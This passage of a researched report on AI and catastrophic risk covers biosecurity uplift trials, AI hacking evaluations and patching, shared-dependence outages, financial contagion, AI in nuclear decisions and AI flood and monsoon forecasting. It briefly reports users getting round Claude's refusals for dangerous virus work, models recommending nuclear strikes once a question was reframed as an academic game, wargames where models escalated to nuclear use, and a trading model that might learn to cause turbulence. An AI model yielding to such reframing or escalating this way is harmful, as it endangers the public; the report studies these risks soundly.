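The trial understates some difficulties a real attacker would face, because the organisers provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine their separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, the models it tested are now more than a year old. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). They found that the 2025 models had made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Some failures that looked like a lack of practical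 skill may therefore have come from bad advice. But the team compared the quality of the advice and did not test newer models with novices in a laboratory, so it is unknown whether novices would do better with them, or by how much.

Lack of practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than it seems. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also writing for SecureBio, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on this barrier. Their warning is based on their team's laboratory experience, not an experiment. Automation could weaken the barrier further. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a survey of trends by a security nonprofit, automated laboratories are already reducing the need for years of hands-on training.

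Novices may not be the most immediate concern either. Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, argues that AI could amplify expertise that organisations already have (quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian). In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers had tried to use its chatbot, Claude, for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some users found ways round the restrictions after Claude refused their first requests. The cases suggest that a trial with novices leaves out an important group of users. They do not establish that anyone was building a weapon, since legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics.

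### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Nobody can run a trial of an epidemic, so researchers have asked experts for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict uncertain events, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with good records. It asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

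| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last case, AI companies keep their models closed and make their restrictions harder to evade, and governments require sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk. The forecast does not show how much each measure contributes.

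Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers would mean that the risk had risen fivefold. But a later panel of 77 forecasters, surveyed after that result, again gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event. The comparison is loose because the two panels had different members, but it suggests that forecasters worry less about good test scores after AI achieves them than they did when the scores were hypothetical.

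The later panel also predicted the results of the laboratory trial, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with language models to complete the core tasks, more than five times the actual share. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%. After learning the results, the panel lowered its median estimate of epidemic risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. It estimated that the risk would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without.

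These estimates are rough guides at best. In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. The forecasters also considered an event far smaller than a global catastrophe. A common threshold for a global catastrophe is the death of 10% of humanity, about 8,000 times as many deaths as in the epidemic they considered.

### From laboratory results to biological protection

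Besides AlphaFold, other AI tools have helped defenders in the laboratory. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such viruses might one day treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics. The result also shows that AI can design a functioning virus, though these infect only bacteria.

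Faster design shortens only part of the work of producing a vaccine. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published, and spent nearly all the time before approval on testing and manufacture. If design took two months in another outbreak, and trials, manufacture and delivery took ten, an AI that completed the design instantly would reduce the total from twelve months to ten. If it also predicted which candidates would fail, it might shorten the trials, but researchers would still have to give people the vaccine and wait to see whether it was safe.

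Detection and screening could help sooner, but there is less evidence that AI has improved them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* describes a model from the start-up Radical Numerics that, the company says, can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. The company's claim doesn't show how many outbreaks the model would catch in use. The same digest reports that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts have praised with reservations. The rules are a safeguard already in place, but their value depends on how many dangerous orders they stop and how many customers find another supplier.

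Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. For now, this is a funded plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. On present evidence, AI has given defenders better laboratory tools, but its effect on how well people are protected is mostly unmeasured.

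### How well AI can hack

Researchers can measure AI's hacking ability more directly, because they can let it attack a computer network that nobody depends on. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023. One set of tests gives models separate problems, such as finding a flaw in a program. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that on the expert-level problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps.

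The institute measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. The institute could not say whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

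The simulated networks lack the active defenders and alarms that a well-protected company would have, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into such a company unnoticed. AI agents did get into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, but they were noticed.

Access to these abilities is spreading quickly through models that anyone can download and whose safeguards users can easily remove. The AI Security Institute found that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber tests, compared with six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute adds that this finding does not predict whether downloadable models will match closed models' more recent jumps in ability. If they do, defenders who get early access to a closed model will have only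 a few months to use it before attackers have something similar.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic tried to use this lead in Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that secure critical software early access to its Mythos models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that these partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. These figures come from Anthropic, partly from a survey of its partners, and don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

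Far fewer flaws have been fixed than found. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws reported in open-source software, which listed 37,966 findings. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that only 217 of these were marked "fixed" seven months after the project began. That is about 0.6% of all the findings, or roughly 4% of the 5,500 that Anthropic counts as verified. Either share is far below the half that defenders need in the extended model above.

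VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger since September, but only 15 fixes. The ledger may undercount fixes because developers may fix a flaw without anyone updating the entry, and the figures do not cover what Glasswing's partners did with flaws in their own products. VulnCheck also sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge a rival source. But these limitations can't easily explain why findings have grown so much faster than fixes.

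People have to check each report before they can write a patch, and unpaid volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe real vulnerabilities. About 1,650 of all the findings were duplicates. AI has made it much easier to search for vulnerabilities, but maintainers still do much of the checking.

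So far, attackers seem to have made little use of these discoveries. Of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, VulnCheck identified only two that anyone had exploited. Most of the findings remain unpublished, which gives defenders more time, but only until an attacker finds the same flaws with a similar model.

### Why the delay before patching matters

A software patch protects only those who have installed it. Releasing it can also help attackers, who compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw that was fixed. AI can speed up this comparison, which may give attackers more time to exploit the flaw before users install the patch, even if users install it as quickly as before.

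Suppose users install a patch at a steady rate over 60 days, and attackers need 45 days to develop an attack. A quarter of users are still exposed when the attacks begin, and the average user spends about 2 days at risk. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, 92% of users are exposed and the average rises to about 25 days. To bring the average back to 2 days, everyone would have to install the patch within about 12 days.

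Installing updates is slow partly because an update can stop other software from working. A hospital may put off updating a system that staff use around the clock, and a factory may run machines that only work with an old version of a program. IBM and Red Hat address part of this problem by rewriting patches to fit the older versions that companies still use. In October 2026 they said they had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws this way, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). They did not name the affected software or say how severe the flaws were, so outsiders cannot judge how much the work achieved. Companies also remain exposed until they install the fixes.

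The AI Security Institute says that frontier AI can strengthen both attackers and defenders and that there is "a critical window to build resilience" (quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*). Glasswing suggests that defenders could use that time better by spending more on the people who check and install patches. An AI system that writes a tested patch with each report would help more than one that only reports more flaws.

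### Software and human bodies

A software company can copy a finished patch to millions of machines in days at almost no cost. People and laboratories cannot change that fast. A vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured, and then be given to each person. The flaws in a given program are also finite, so defenders could in principle find nearly all of them, but they have no comparable list of possible pathogens to work through. Air filters and masks come closest to a general defense because they work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, but someone has to install the filters building by building.

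The same physical obstacles slow attackers. Only 9 of the 153 people in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks in eight weeks, even with equipment and materials provided. A hacker whose attack fails can try again within minutes, and can copy a successful attack for free. AI therefore affects both sides of cyber conflicts almost immediately. In biology, it first speeds up reading and design, and leaves most of the practical work to people. Automated laboratories could shorten that work for both sides, but defenders would still have to protect whole populations.

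Cyberattacks and pathogens also differ in the harm they can do. An organisation with good backups can usually rebuild its computers after an attack, as Hugging Face did, and most cyberattacks kill nobody. They add to global catastrophic risk mainly because they might disable power, payment and health systems. A pathogen spreads by itself and may kill people before anyone has identified it. A small shift in attackers' favour in biology could therefore add more to global catastrophic risk than a large one in computing, even though AI's effect on hacking is currently much better documented.

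This difference also affects where controls can work. A hacker needs little more than a computer and a suitable model, and anyone can download a model. Someone who wants to make a virus generally needs physical materials, so a supplier can still refuse an order after an AI model has given dangerous advice. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study assumed that all major economies would require suppliers to check their orders. If only some did, a customer refused by one supplier could try another abroad.

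## Networks, markets and nuclear crises: whether AI makes failures spread faster

Power, payment and health systems can also fail without an attacker. A faulty update can stop millions of computers, a drop in share prices can turn into a panic, and a false alarm can bring nuclear states close to war. AI could make such failures worse if many organisations depend on the same model or supplier, because one fault can then stop them all. It could also make them worse if machines respond to events faster than people can check the responses, because a mistake can then do great harm before anyone intervenes.

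### Shared dependence

A common-mode failure happens when many units fail at once because they depend on the same component, supplier or model. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that 20 or more fail on the same day is about one in 40 billion billion. If all 100 instead rely on one supplier that has a 1% chance of failing, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. A firm couldn't tell these two cases apart from its own record, because it would fail on an average of one day in a hundred in both.

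The table compares these cases with three other invented arrangements.

| Arrangement | Average failures per day | Chance that 20 or more fail | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm runs its own system | 1 | 1 in 40 billion billion | Practically none |
| One supplier, 1% chance of failure | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| One supplier, 0.1% chance of failure | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Five suppliers with 20 firms each, 1% chance of failure | 1 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
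| One supplier, 1% chance of failure; each firm has a backup that works 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.002% | Practically none |

Like the joined power grid, a reliable shared supplier can reduce the average number of failures but make a mass failure far more likely. Splitting the 100 firms among five suppliers makes it more likely that 20 fail together but almost rules out losing all 100. Backups work best here, provided they have no hidden dependence on the same supplier.

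Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures may become correlated if essential institutions share models, infrastructure or decision pipelines. This dependence can be hard to see, because a bank and its insurer might buy software from different companies without knowing that both products run on the same frontier model. A second opinion from that model would also be a poor check on the first, because both could contain the same error.

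### Reactions faster than people can check

Fast automatic reactions often prevent harm. A fuse, for example, cuts the current before a wire catches fire, faster than any electrician could. Automatic reactions are dangerous when they make the problem worse. Suppose each round of a crisis does 10% more damage than the last, and people need an hour to understand and stop it. They can stop the crisis during the first round if a round takes a day, but if a round takes a minute, 60 rounds pass in that hour and the damage per round grows about 300-fold.

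AI could therefore make a crisis worse even if its decisions were no worse than a person's. It could also help by shortening the hour that people need to find the fault. The net effect depends on whether AI shortens that hour more than it shortens the time a failure takes to spread.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that looks for signs of an attack. The software has access to the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, so a fault in the software can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a routine update. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), the software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. The software tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed.

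CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed more than eight million devices, Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports. Television stations went off the air, airlines cancelled flights and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. The insurer Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

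Many of the crashed machines could not start properly to receive a corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July.

The product uses machine learning, but AI did not cause the crash. The fault did so much damage because CrowdStrike sent the same file to so many customers at once. Four earlier updates of this kind had worked, which gave the company misplaced confidence in its tests. It now releases such updates in stages. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. But a slower release leaves customers exposed to new attacks for longer.

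### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the company's outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 to automation meant to make a database service, DynamoDB, more reliable. One program plans which network addresses the database should use, and three identical programs in separate places put the plans into effect. One of the three was running unusually slowly. It checked at the start that its plan was the newest, but before it finished, another program installed a newer one. The slow program then overwrote the newer plan with its old one, and a clean-up routine deleted the old plan. This left the database with no address, and the automation could not repair the fault.

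Running three programs protected AWS against one of them failing, but not against a flaw in how they worked together. Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours. By then the failure had spread to the system that manages AWS's servers. That system had lost track of many of them, and its attempts to register them again took so long that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this.

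Another automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. AWS removes servers that fail a health check, but many new servers were failing only because their network connections were not ready, so the safeguard took working servers out of service until engineers turned it off. The event lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The Nation Thailand's *AWS restores services after overnight DNS failure in US-EAST-1 region* (2025) reports that it affected Amazon's own shop and many outside services. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million.

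This was a failure of conventional automation, and AWS did not blame AI in its account. It is still a good example of machines acting on outdated or misleading information faster than people could correct them.

### Why neither outage became a global catastrophe

Both outages left equipment intact, so once people understood the fault, they could restore the old service rather than build a new one. Many alternatives also kept working. By Microsoft's count, the CrowdStrike update affected fewer than 1% of Windows machines. During the AWS outage, servers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could use those copies, though with delays.

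The outages were also short. A hospital can postpone operations for a day and a shop can take cash, but generators run out of fuel and pharmacies run out of stock if a failure lasts for weeks. An outage could contribute to a global catastrophe if it cut off food, water and power supplies across many countries for that long, or if it happened during a severe pandemic or war.

The AWS outage gives one reason to worry about longer failures. AWS engineers had to repair some internal tools before they could continue the recovery, and customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. If repair crews come to rely on AI for diagnosis, an outage that disables the AI could also slow repairs.

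### Similar models in financial markets

Banks and investment funds can fail together even when all their computers are working. If many of them use similar models trained on similar data, they may try to sell the same assets or withdraw loans from the same borrowers at the same time. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, identified this vulnerability in its 2024 report *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The board's other main concerns were dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poorly understood models and data.

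When funds share a model, the market can be calmer on most days but fall further in a crisis. Suppose 100 funds own the same shares, and each fund that sells pushes the price down by 0.1%. If the funds use varied models, with the price falls at which they sell spread evenly between 0 and 20%, their sales double a 4% fall to 8% and a 6% fall to 12%. If every fund instead uses a model that sells after a 5% fall, a 4% fall causes no sales, but a 6% fall makes all 100 funds sell and becomes 16%.

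In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI could compress a crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. In a crisis, each institution has to decide whether to stay in the market or get out, and those that sell first get the best price. They think AI could also calm a market if the models quickly classified a shock as harmless. They recommend that central banks use their own AI and prepare emergency lending that starts automatically. This would let the authorities keep up, but a badly designed trigger could cause them to lend billions by mistake.

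In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that it makes more money in turbulent markets and begin to cause turbulence, even though nobody had told it to.

All of these dangers are modelled, and the closest observed cases come from older automated trading. In August 2007 many funds that traded on similar statistical rules lost heavily within a few days, apparently because one or more of them had to sell, which pushed down the prices of shares the others also held. On 6 May 2010 American share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes, after fast-trading programs amplified the effect of a large automated sale. An automatic five-second pause in one important market helped to end the fall, and prices soon recovered most of the loss. These cases show that similar or very fast programs can amplify a shock, but not how often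 AI would do so or how bad the result would be.

There is better evidence that financial firms depend on the same suppliers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of British financial firms said they already used AI. The three most common suppliers in each category made up 73% of the cloud providers they named and 44% of the model providers. But only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure may be out of date, because the survey predates most of the recent progress in AI agents.

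AI also has benefits for finance that are easier to measure. The US Treasury said machine learning helped it prevent or recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. But fraud causes steady losses that banks can plan for, so catching it does much less to reduce systemic risk than better supervision could. Supervisors can use AI to search thousands of reports for signs of trouble, or to find banks with the same hidden exposure. This could reduce the chance of a crisis if they act on the warnings, but supervisors who use the same models as the banks may overlook the same dangers.

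### Where AI could enter nuclear decisions

A financial crash would probably need to set off other crises before it killed on the scale of a global catastrophe. A nuclear war could do so directly. AI could affect the decisions that lead to one at four points:

- *Warning* systems use satellites and radar to detect missile launches. AI could help to distinguish a launch from a harmless event.
- *Intelligence* tools could combine images and signals to find an opponent's weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that locating missiles and submarines would make a surprise attack more feasible. Each side would then have to worry about losing the weapons it keeps for retaliation.
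- *Advice* could come from a model that predicts what an opponent will do and recommends a response.
- *Command* systems carry orders to the forces. AI could route messages, protect the network from intruders or, in the most dangerous case, launch weapons itself.

Military command systems are becoming more closely linked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an American plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed forces, with AI organising the incoming information. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. AI could then determine what a president sees before deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, though this integration doesn't give it the authority to launch them.

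### Whether better warning prevents false alarms

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Investigators later found that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

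This is a good argument for better warning systems. A program that had learned to recognise such reflections might never have raised the alarm, and the outcome would not have depended on Petrov's scepticism. But Petrov was sceptical partly because he knew the system was new and had faults, and an officer with a more reliable system might have believed the alarm.

Better warning makes war by mistake less likely only if officers' trust in the system grows by a smaller factor than false alarms fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces ten serious false alarms in a decade and officers believe one in a thousand. The chance that they believe a false alarm is then about 1% per decade. If AI reduces the false alarms to two and officers remain as sceptical, the chance falls to 0.2%. But if the system's good record leads them to believe one false alarm in a hundred, it rises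 to 2%.

Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train the system on simulations. An opponent could try to deceive it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that frontier AI is vulnerable to clever manipulation, and that leaders who don't recognise its limits may rely on it too heavily in a crisis.

### Language models in simulated crises

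Researchers have tested language models as advisers by having them run imaginary countries. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each led a country for 14 simulated days. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

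None of the models significantly reduced tensions during the game, and some escalated suddenly without a clear pattern. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21% of actions. The eight countries took nearly 600 actions per game, so GPT-3.5 still averaged about one nuclear attack in each game that started peacefully. GPT-4-Base, a version not trained for safety or to follow instructions, chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and all five models are long out of date.

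Simple changes can reduce the danger. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Making its output less random cut its average escalation score by 48%. Instructing it to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their results show that careful users can get calmer advice, but tensions still rose during the game. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and an official who wanted aggressive advice could presumably change the instructions too.

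Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more detailed game. Two models led rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game also included accidents, which replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one without the opponent knowing about the switch.

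In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the opponent's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
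| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the three cases in the last column, Gemini chose strategic war once and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice from lower levels of nuclear action. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently under a deadline.

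The rules explain some of this aggression. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, a large enough gain won the game, and lives lost did not count in any of the conditions for winning. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and all three models now have successors. His rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. They are better evidence that these models did not treat the first use of a nuclear weapon as forbidden.

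Small changes in wording can also alter the advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models the same imaginary crisis in different languages. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, which is a serious flaw in an adviser. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the question was framed as a move in an academic game.

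### What nuclear powers have agreed on human control

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision itself. Neither commitment is a treaty. The second includes China but is narrower, because it does not mention the warnings and advice on which the decision depends.

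Wider agreement has been difficult. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a UN resolution on human control in December 2025, and that these states objected to its language as vague. The Russian outlet, relaying the South China Morning Post, also reports that the three countries discussed the issue at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, but it doesn't give the outcome. At a meeting on 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

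Older arms control agreements are also weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that nuclear states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI issues. This is plausible because leaders have little to gain from letting AI start a war.

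In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed more specific rules, which neither government has endorsed. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that they want to bar AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents. A malfunctioning system might otherwise leave a government with only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered an attack. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different arrangements.

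A definition of human control would have to cover more than who gives the final order. A president who has five minutes to act on an AI system's warning and cannot check it independently is formally in control but may have little real choice. Compliance would be hard to verify because satellite images show missile silos but not software. One proposed remedy is to keep launch systems physically separate from any network that runs AI, with people carrying out each step between them. If a nuclear state allowed inspections, inspectors could confirm that no cable connects the systems more easily than they could check a program.

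## Warning and public agreement: whether AI helps societies respond

Most disasters leave more time to decide than a missile warning does. A large river often takes days to flood a town, and an epidemic takes weeks to spread through a country. A warning can prevent harm in that time only if instruments detect the danger, forecasters predict where it will strike, and the message reaches people who believe it and have the means to act. AI has improved the forecasts, but there is much less evidence about whether it improves the steps that follow.

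In a hypothetical example, a flood threatens 1,000 households. Forecasters predict it in time for 80% of them, the warning reaches 70% of those, 60% of the households it reaches believe it, and half of that group can afford to move their families and belongings. The warning then protects 168 households. The table shows what happens if one or more of these shares improves.

| Improvement | Households protected |
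|---|---|
| None | 168 |
| Forecast covers 95% | 200 |
| Forecast covers everyone | 210 |
| Forecast covers 95%, and its better record raises belief to 75% | 249 |
| 80% of believers can afford to act | 269 |

Even a perfect forecast would protect only a quarter more households if nothing else changed. A good forecasting record can build trust, which makes better forecasts more valuable, but false alarms can reduce that trust.

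### Weather and flood forecasts

Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, which takes a supercomputer. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and once trained they are much faster and cheaper to run. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, put its first AI model into regular service in February 2025. A second followed on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). It runs alongside the physics-based system and produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather.

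ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the AI model improved on the physics-based forecasts by up to 25% but did worse at predicting conditions high in the atmosphere. Large errors matter most for warnings. ECMWF (2026) found that outside the tropics the AI model typically makes 10–20% fewer of them in winter temperature forecasts five days ahead, and occasionally 50% fewer, though it is not always better in Europe.

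These results come from ordinary weather. The training data contain nothing like the sudden cooling that would follow a nuclear war or a very large volcanic eruption, so physics-based models would probably be a better guide to such events.

AI may help most where people had few forecasts before. Many rivers, especially in poorer countries, have no gauges to measure flow, and hydrologists normally need long records from a river to calibrate a model of it. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and Dube, 2024) describes an AI model trained on rivers with gauges and applied to rivers without them. Its five-day forecasts of extreme floods were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates, or better. It also predicted floods of a size that occurs about once in five years as well as the global system predicted floods that occur every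 year.

Google built this model into a free public service, which covered more than 80 countries in early 2024. A later version was as accurate seven days ahead as the original was at five, according to Google's *How we’re helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*. Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*, reports that the forecasts now reach 150 countries, where more than 2 billion people live. Google now also forecasts flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead.

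The figure of 2 billion counts people who live in areas covered by Google's flood maps. According to WorldPop, a research group that supplies Google with population maps, the company estimates coverage by laying its flood maps over the population maps. People are counted whether or not they have a phone or any local official reads the forecast. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* notes that less than half of developing countries have access to a warning system for several kinds of hazard.

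### Money and organisation

Aid agencies have begun to act on the forecasts. Google describes two programmes in Nigeria. In Adamawa state, the UN's humanitarian office starts preparing shelters when severe flooding is forecast. In Kogi state, the charity GiveDirectly used the forecasts to send people cash before a flood, and some spent it on sandbags or on leaving. This is Google's own account of its partners' work, and it does not compare the families who received cash with families who did not.

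Better evidence comes from Bangladesh, where the World Food Programme sent more than 20,000 households about $53 each just before a flood peaked in July 2020. Researchers found that these households were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received nothing. The money made it possible to act on the forecast, which did not depend on AI.

Organisation can matter as much as money. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh. In 2007 a storm at least as strong killed about 3,400, after the country had built shelters and trained thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from door to door. Rich countries can still fail to act on warnings. In July 2021, European forecasters warned of severe flooding in western Germany days in advance, but officials in the Ahr valley called for an evacuation only late on the evening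 of the flood, when the water had already trapped people in their homes. More than 130 people died there. A more accurate forecast would have made little difference if officials had responded in the same way.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

India has tried to get an AI monsoon forecast to the farmers who need it. Only about 55% of its farmland has irrigation, and elsewhere farmers have to guess when the sustained monsoon rains will begin. Seeds sown after a brief early shower may die in the dry weeks that follow, but farmers who wait too long lose part of the growing season.

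Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested whether AI could predict this date. They defined the start of the rains as the first five-day wet spell typical of a place's rainy season, after the date when the monsoon normally reaches the southern state of Kerala. They compared forecasts from six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model with a simple baseline, the average start date in past years. Experienced farmers learn little from a forecast that is no more accurate than that average.

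In the part of central India that depends most on the monsoon, most of the models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the true date than the average was. At 16 to 30 days, most models matched the average or did worse, although some kept an advantage for about three weeks. The physics-based model was among the best, so AI's main advantage here is its low cost, which would allow a poor country to produce and test its own forecasts without a supercomputer.

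The monsoon starts only once a year, so the main test period, 2019 to 2024, gave only six cases per place. The team also tested the models on 1965 to 1978, which predates most models' training data, and many again beat the average. No model was best everywhere, and most were overconfident. If events that a model rates as 70% likely happen only half the time, a farmer who plants whenever the forecast probability is above 60% will plant too often. The researchers therefore corrected the probabilities and combined two models, ECMWF's and one from Google, before the agriculture ministry sent out the results.

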